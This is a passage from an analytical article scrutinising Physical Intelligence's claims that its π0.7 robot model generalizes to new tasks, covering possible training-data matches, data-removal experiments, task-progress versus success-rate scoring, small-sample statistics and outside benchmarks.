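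The first premise is right, but it weakens the company's claim that the model can do new things. Success at a task is weaker evidence for that claim when it is hard to tell whether the task is new. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Ai and colleagues describe the environment and task in the coached runs as "entirely unseen". Novelty is also a matter of degree, and a search for similar episodes can help establish how new a task is. The company published the closest episodes it found for the air fryer, and could do the same for the French press, the rice cooker and the bagel.

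The second premise is a reasonable definition, and remixing skills is hard. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, 2026) reports that standard training often leaves VLAs unable to handle new situations, even those that only require a new combination of the same sub-skills. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) cites research suggesting that VLAs rely heavily on memorised trajectories in unfamiliar settings. A robot model that could reliably remix its skills would therefore be a real advance.

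But the definition cannot show that π0.7 was remixing in the air fryer runs, which leaves open The Decoder's question of whether it was recalling something very similar. The coach also did much of the combining, so the coached run is better evidence that π0.7 can do individual steps on an unfamiliar appliance than that it can combine them to complete a task.

People need to know which tasks will work before they rely on a robot, so it matters whether π0.7's success at a new task depended on similar examples in its training data. This makes no difference to a user whose task has already worked. If the potato ends up in the air fryer, that user doesn't need to know whether the training data included a bottle being put into one.

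If success depends on similar examples hidden in the training data, two tasks that look equally new to a user may turn out very differently. The air fryer in the DROID video has a drawer, but other air fryers have a lid on top. π0.7 might manage the one with a drawer because of the DROID recordings and fail with the one with a lid, and the user would have no way to predict this.

Test results would also be a poor guide to how well the model works for customers. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks with a close match in its training data and 20% of the time on the rest. If all the company's test tasks have a close match, it measures 80%. If only half of its customers' tasks do, they get 50% on average, and they don't know in advance which tasks those are. These numbers are invented, but the gap would arise whenever the test tasks are closer to the training data than the customers'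 tasks are.

Users could find out whether the robot can do a task by having it try, since even the long kitchen tasks take at most five minutes. That would work well in a factory with one fixed job, but less well in a home, where the objects keep changing and a failed attempt might break something.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own study, that developers may now want to include every common task in the training data rather than generalize beyond it. Shallow generalization might then not matter much. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but want developers to state it openly, and they doubt that filling in between hidden examples is always as good in practice. For π0.7, broad coverage of kitchen work would be valuable, but it would be a different product from a model that can do jobs outside its data, and a customer would want a list of what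 the data covers.

### What removing data showed

Physical Intelligence has published one experiment that bears directly on where π0.7's ability to do new tasks comes from. Removing the most task-diverse fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth did. The two retrained models had the same amount of data, so the difference between them should come from what the data contained.

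Ai and colleagues conclude that π0.7 can use a greater variety of training tasks to perform better on unseen ones. The experiment supports this within its limits, but they acknowledge that very large datasets are hard to divide cleanly by diversity, and they don't explain how they measured diversity.

Either remixing or retrieval could produce this result. An unusual recording, such as one of a robot pressing down a coffee plunger, is most likely to be in the most diverse fifth of the data. Removing that fifth therefore takes away both the variety needed for remixing and the close matches needed for retrieval.

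Removing a random fifth would rarely delete every close match. If $k$ recordings closely resemble a test task, and each has a 20% chance of removal, the chance of losing all of them is

$$P(\text{all removed}) = 0.2^{\,k}$$

With two such recordings, the chance is 4%, and with five it is about 0.03%. A model that relied on a few close matches would therefore usually perform about as well after the random removal but worse after the targeted one, which is the pattern the company reports.

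An experiment on DROID suggests that variety itself also helps. Khazatsky and colleagues took 7,362 recordings from 20 scenes and the same number at random from the whole dataset. They combined each set with demonstrations of a test task and trained a model on the mixture. The more varied set led to better performance when they altered the task, for instance by adding distracting objects. Both models had demonstrations of the task, so hidden copies of it probably don't explain the difference. But these were familiar tasks in altered conditions, so the result may not carry over to new tasks.

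### A decisive test

The most direct test would be to remove every air fryer recording from the training data, retrain π0.7 and repeat the coached task. Staff would have to search the images as well as the labels, and remove the two home episodes, the relevant DROID recordings and any human video that shows an air fryer. If the runs used subgoal images, staff would also have to retrain the image generator without this material. They could leave the backbone's original web training alone, so that the model would still recognise an air fryer but would not have trained on recordings of anyone using one.

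Comparing several versions of the model would make the result easier to interpret:

| Recordings removed before retraining | Expected if π0.7 relies on close matches | Expected if π0.7 remixes |
|---|---|---|
| An equal number of random kitchen recordings | little change | little change |
| All air fryer recordings | large drop | small drop |
| All recordings of air fryers, drawers and pull-out baskets | large drop | large drop |

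If π0.7 still did well when trained without the drawer and basket recordings as well, it would be generalizing in the strict sense, since it would have no examples of that kind of opening to draw on. Each version would need many attempts, because two models trained on nearly the same data can differ by chance. Physical Intelligence can probably afford this test, since it has already retrained π0.7 twice with a fifth of the data missing.

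An easier test, with no retraining, would be to build an appliance that no dataset contains, such as a box whose drawer opens only after the gripper slides a latch sideways, and coach π0.7 through loading it. Staff could also search the data for air fryers with drawers and air fryers with lids, then coach π0.7 through using one of each. If the search found only one type and π0.7 did equally well with the other, a hidden match in the data would be a much less likely explanation for its success.

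## Success rates on untrained tasks and how far they can be checked

Even by the company's own figures, π0.7 fails noticeably more often on tasks outside its training. Ai and colleagues write that its success rate is often above 90% on trained tasks. On new tasks, and on familiar tasks with a robot that has no data for them, it is between 60% and 80%. That means 20 to 40 failures per hundred attempts, compared with fewer than ten on many trained tasks. The gap matters more for a robot that has to do several jobs in a row. If attempts are independent, the odds look like this:

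| Success rate | Failures per 100 attempts | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 80% | 20 | 11% |
| 60% | 40 | 0.6% |

The company doesn't list the tasks behind the 60% to 80% range. The only one with a printed success rate is folding shirts on the UR5e, at 80%. Ai and colleagues chart success rates for the new short tasks but only task progress for the coached kitchen tasks, so it is unclear whether the range includes coached runs. The range presumably excludes attempts at the air fryer task from a single command, for which they publish no score.

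The range also depends on which tasks the company chose to test. Ai and colleagues write that they can "often" get the model to do new, simple tasks just by prompting it, which implies that prompting sometimes fails, but they name no short task that the model couldn't do. If they tried such tasks and left them out of the paper, the true range would extend lower.

### What task progress can hide

Many of the paper's charts show task progress, which is usually higher than the success rate because unfinished attempts still earn points. Suppose a task is worth $M$ points, success requires all of them, and the average task progress is $P$. The success rate $S$ then has to lie in this range:

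$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - M(1-P)\bigr) \;\le\; S \;\le\; P$$

For an average progress of $P$, the success rate is highest, at $P$, when every failed attempt scores zero. It is lowest when failed attempts miss as few points as possible. Loading the air fryer is scored out of four points, so average progress of 80% could mean any success rate from 20% to 80%. Toasting a bagel is scored out of seven, so a robot could average 80% without ever completing the task.

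BEHAVIOR, a Stanford challenge for household robots, ranks entries by partial credit, the share of a task's goals that they meet. Its *Challenge Leaderboard* describes this as a smoother and more reliable way to compare models than a binary success rate. That is a good argument when most attempts fail, since two models that never finish a task may still differ a lot. But people who use a robot need the whole task done, and BEHAVIOR also lists full success rates alongside the partial scores.

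### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

The paper reports both measures for shirt folding. The company had collected most of its folding data on a small, light two-armed robot and none on the UR5e, which also has two arms. Ai and colleagues describe the UR5e as hard to steer because its heavy arms have high inertia and its grippers are relatively imprecise. It is also one of the rarest robots in the training data.

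For comparison, the company gave the same task to ten human operators from its most experienced 2%, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation across all its robots. They knew the smaller robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, which was meant to mirror π0.7's position. Each operator made three attempts, with no practice before the first. The model and the operators had the same time limit and scoring, and both started with the shirt flat on the table.

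| | π0.7 (GC) | Ten expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| Average progress in failed attempts (calculated) | about 28% | about 53% |

Each attempt could earn up to six points, one for each of three folds and up to three for the quality of the finished shirt. Only a full score counted as success. An attempt that completed all three folds but earned only two points for quality would therefore score 83% on task progress and still count as a failure.

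Because every success scores 100%, the two published averages are enough to work out how badly the failures went:

$$\text{average progress in failed attempts} = \frac{P - S}{1 - S}$$

By this calculation, π0.7's failed attempts averaged 28%, or fewer than two of the six points, while the operators' averaged 53%, or about three points. When π0.7 failed, it probably went wrong earlier than the operators did or left a much worse fold. Each figure probably rests on only a handful of failures, so the difference could be due to chance.

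In the web article, Ai and colleagues write that π0.7 could fold laundry on this robot "consistently" and that its success rate "matches" that of the experts. "Consistently" is generous, since the model fails one time in five. The experts were steering an awkward robot through a job they had never done on it, so the match is little evidence of how either would compare with a person folding by hand, or with the same operators after a week of practice. The phrase "first attempts" is also slightly loose, since each operator's second and third tries came after some experience of the task. The paper doesn't break the results down by attempt, which would show how fast people improved.

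The version of π0.7 in this comparison also used generated subgoal images, and the paper gives no exact figure for the model without them. The paper also doesn't report how long the folds took, so the model may have matched the operators' success rate at a different speed.

The 80% success rate on the UR5e is not directly comparable with success rates on the company's usual laundry test, in which the robot takes a crumpled item from a basket, folds it and stacks it on a pile. Starting with a flat shirt is easier because finding the corners of a crumpled shirt is a substantial part of folding it.

 

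The result is still impressive, and Ai and colleagues point to a practical use for it. They say demonstrations are much cheaper to record on light, easily steered robots than on industrial arms. If skills transfer to the arms even 80% of the time, the arms could generate the missing data by practising without an operator.

### How much 30 attempts can show

Ten operators made three attempts each, which matches the total of 30 that Ai and colleagues state. But no whole number of successes out of 30 gives the reported 80.6%, since 24 is 80.0% and 25 is 83.3%. A total of 31 attempts with 25 successes would give 80.6%. It would also fit the task progress figure of 90.9%, which is 169 of the 186 points available in 31 attempts. No whole number of points out of the 180 available in 30 attempts rounds to that figure. One extra attempt would therefore explain both percentages, though the paper doesn't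 mention one. The discrepancy barely affects the result, but the published description of the trials is slightly off.

The paper does not report how many attempts the robot made. If its 80% success rate is exact and attempts are scored in whole points, 10, 20 or 25 attempts could not produce the reported 85.6% task progress. The figures are consistent with 15 attempts (12 successes and 77 of 90 points), 30 attempts (24 successes and 154 of 180 points), and some larger numbers.

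The number matters because a success rate from a few attempts is imprecise. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ attempts:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, the formula gives a 95% interval. For an observed success rate of 80%:

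| Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 15 | 55% to 93% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Thirty attempts are too few to tell whether π0.7's underlying success rate is close to the bottom of the company's 60% to 80% range or as high as its rate on many trained tasks.

Comparing two imprecise rates adds to the uncertainty. If the robot made 30 attempts and the expert operators 31, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 20 percentage points, so the data are consistent with the model being clearly worse or clearly better than the operators. Ai and colleagues call the results "comparable", which is therefore a safer description than "matches". The 5.3-point gap in task progress could easily be chance too.

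The operators' attempts also carry less information than 31 independent ones would, because a person who struggles on one attempt will probably struggle on the next. If $m$ is the number of attempts per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With three attempts each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, 30 attempts are worth about 19.

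Small samples are common in robotics. NVIDIA, in introducing its simulated benchmark RoboLab, calculates that 1,030 runs reduce the error to about two percentage points when the success rate is near 90%, and says most published benchmarks use too few runs to establish a difference between two models. On a real robot, 1,030 five-minute kitchen runs would take 86 hours, plus the time to reset the kitchen. A hundred runs would be more realistic, and reporting the number of attempts would require no extra runs.

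### When the robots differ more

Shirt folding was the hardest of several tests of cross-embodiment transfer, in which a robot does a task using data collected only on other robots. The paper charts the results without giving the values in the text, but Ai and colleagues describe how the older models fell behind as the robots became less alike.

| Task | Robots that supplied the data | Robot in the test | Reported result |
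|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | several types | small, two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | UR5e, two arms | small, two arms | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | small, two arms | UR5e, one arm | π0.7 did far better than both older models |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | small, two arms | UR5e, two arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

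Setting a table was the most favourable case, because the models could learn what the task had in common across several robots. In the other tests, the data came from only one type of robot. The tasks also became harder as the differences between the robots grew, since folding cloth requires more precision than placing a cup on a table. The results support the company's claim that π0.7 transfers skills better than its predecessors, but they don't show how much each added difference between robots reduces performance. To measure that, the company would have to run one task on a series of increasingly different robots.

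The scoring rules for the grocery bag test allow staff to give language commands during the task, with a "timing-sensitive instruction handoff". If they did, a person helped decide when the robot should move on, and π0.7's lead could partly come from following instructions better.

Ai and colleagues tested the older models, π0.5 and π0.6, with two ways of controlling the arms, by joint positions and by gripper positions, and found no substantial difference. Using joint positions in the main tests therefore probably didn't put the older models at a disadvantage.

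### Comparisons within one company

The paper compares π0.7 only with human operators and other Physical Intelligence models. Comparing it with the company's own models is a reasonable way to measure progress between versions, because the company knows how to run them and can test them on the same robots. Some of these models are also hard to beat, because the company had tuned each of them for a single job.

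But these comparisons cannot show how π0.7 ranks against models from other developers. The company also chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and ran the tests. Ai and colleagues don't report whether the people scoring the runs knew which model they were watching, which matters most for judgements such as the quality of a fold. The company also has money at stake. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion.

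None of this suggests that the results are false. The paper reports the lower success rate on untrained tasks, as well as a task progress figure on which the humans scored higher. But a buyer couldn't rely on the 60% to 80% range until someone else had repeated the tests.

### Outside tests of related models

No outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7. Researchers have tested several of its predecessors, particularly π0 and π0.5, which Physical Intelligence has openly released.

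*RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a test of models on real robot arms. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks, and its organisers record both full success and partial progress. They publish every video and recorded movement so that others can check the scores. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that collects results, listed π0.5 with a 17.67% success rate and a partial-progress score of 31.27 in February 2026. The leading model at the time, DM0, had a 37.3% success rate and a partial-progress score of 49.08. The page doesn't specify whether a single version of π0.5 attempted all 30 tasks, which would be harder than using a separately tuned version for each.

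Simulated tests have also given low scores. NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard publishes raw counts, including a set in which π0-FAST, a variant of π0, succeeded in 98 of 420 runs. Readers can use these counts to calculate the 95% interval, which is roughly 20% to 28%. For π0.5, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* relays a score of 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark. That figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which was promoting its own compressed version of the model.

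| Model | Test | Success rate or score |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Table30, real robots | 17.67% |
| π0 | Table30, real robots | 9% |
| π0-FAST | RoboLab, simulation, one set of 420 runs | 23.3% |
| π0 | RoboLab, simulation, the same set | 6.4% |
| π0.5 | MolmoSpaces | 20.5% |

These figures are far below 60% to 80%, but they are not estimates of π0.7's success rate, because π0.7 is a newer model and the tasks, robots and preparation all differ. Even in the company's own tests, π0.5 did well at setting a table but very poorly when coached through the air fryer task. The outside results mainly show how much a success rate depends on who chooses the tasks, and why a range measured on one company's selection may not apply to another's.

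In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that dependence. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings and ran two models on each, using the kind of robot used in the DROID dataset. *RoboArena* required double-blind comparisons so that evaluators' expectations could not favour a model. More than 600 paired runs produced a ranking of seven models. By 17 July 2026 the project had collected 10,783 runs, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

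RoboArena relies on volunteers, and It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks models with few results. RoboArena is also not fully independent of Physical Intelligence, since Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both RoboArena and π0.7. Its rankings are based on which of two models evaluators preferred, so they don't measure how often either one finishes a job.

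The *RoboDojo* benchmark (2026) would also be an especially suitable test of π0.7's claims. It includes eight "Open" tasks, whose instructions are new but whose required skills appear in the training data in other contexts. This is very close to what Physical Intelligence means by compositional generalization. The benchmark covers simulated and real robots, and its public leaderboard reports results for 30 models.

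*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests in simulation whether π0.5 and three other robot models act on their instructions at all. It keeps the starting scene and the robot's position fixed and changes only the text, either replacing a noun or substituting a random sentence. If a robot still completes the original task when given a random sentence, it must be relying on the scene. Running the same test on π0.7 would help show how much of its success with coaching comes from the coach's words.

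### Evidence from practice

Companies that deploy robots offer another kind of evidence, but so far only for models tuned on the companies' own data. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes accounts by two partners that had used π0.5 and π0.6. One of them, Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy with π0.6. If that is a share of working time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control. Ultra keeps a remote team ready to step in when the model has trouble.

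The other partner, Weave, folds laundry for customers in San Francisco, and its robots also rely on remote specialists. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. These large gains came from data about the exact job, which a zero-shot model doesn't have.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced that outside developers could apply to use its latest models through an API, an online service that their own software can call. The announcement gives three examples of difficulties that partners met: a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop, and a manufactured part that landed in the wrong position. Some partners also had trouble with network connections.

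Problems like these mostly involve small physical details. A robot can recognise a scoop and still keep spilling the ingredient from it, and a better plan would not help much. One partner, Almond, spent four days on the company's routine of recording, training and testing to get its robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the partners' robots became.

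It also doesn't name the model behind the service. Physical Intelligence lists the API directly above π0.7 on its homepage, with no newer model in between, but the company could be offering a model it hasn't described publicly. The partners' failures are therefore not documented failures of π0.7. But the partners still need new recordings, as one would expect if untrained tasks fail 20 to 40% of the time, since few businesses could tolerate that rate.

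The service may make outside comparisons easier. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, notes that developers used to demonstrate their own models, which made the models hard to compare. A robot maker with access can now train Physical Intelligence's model and a rival on the same recordings and run both on the same machine. But the company says the service provides models after fine-tuning, so such a comparison would measure how well a model learns a job from new data. The 60% to 80% range is for jobs without such data.
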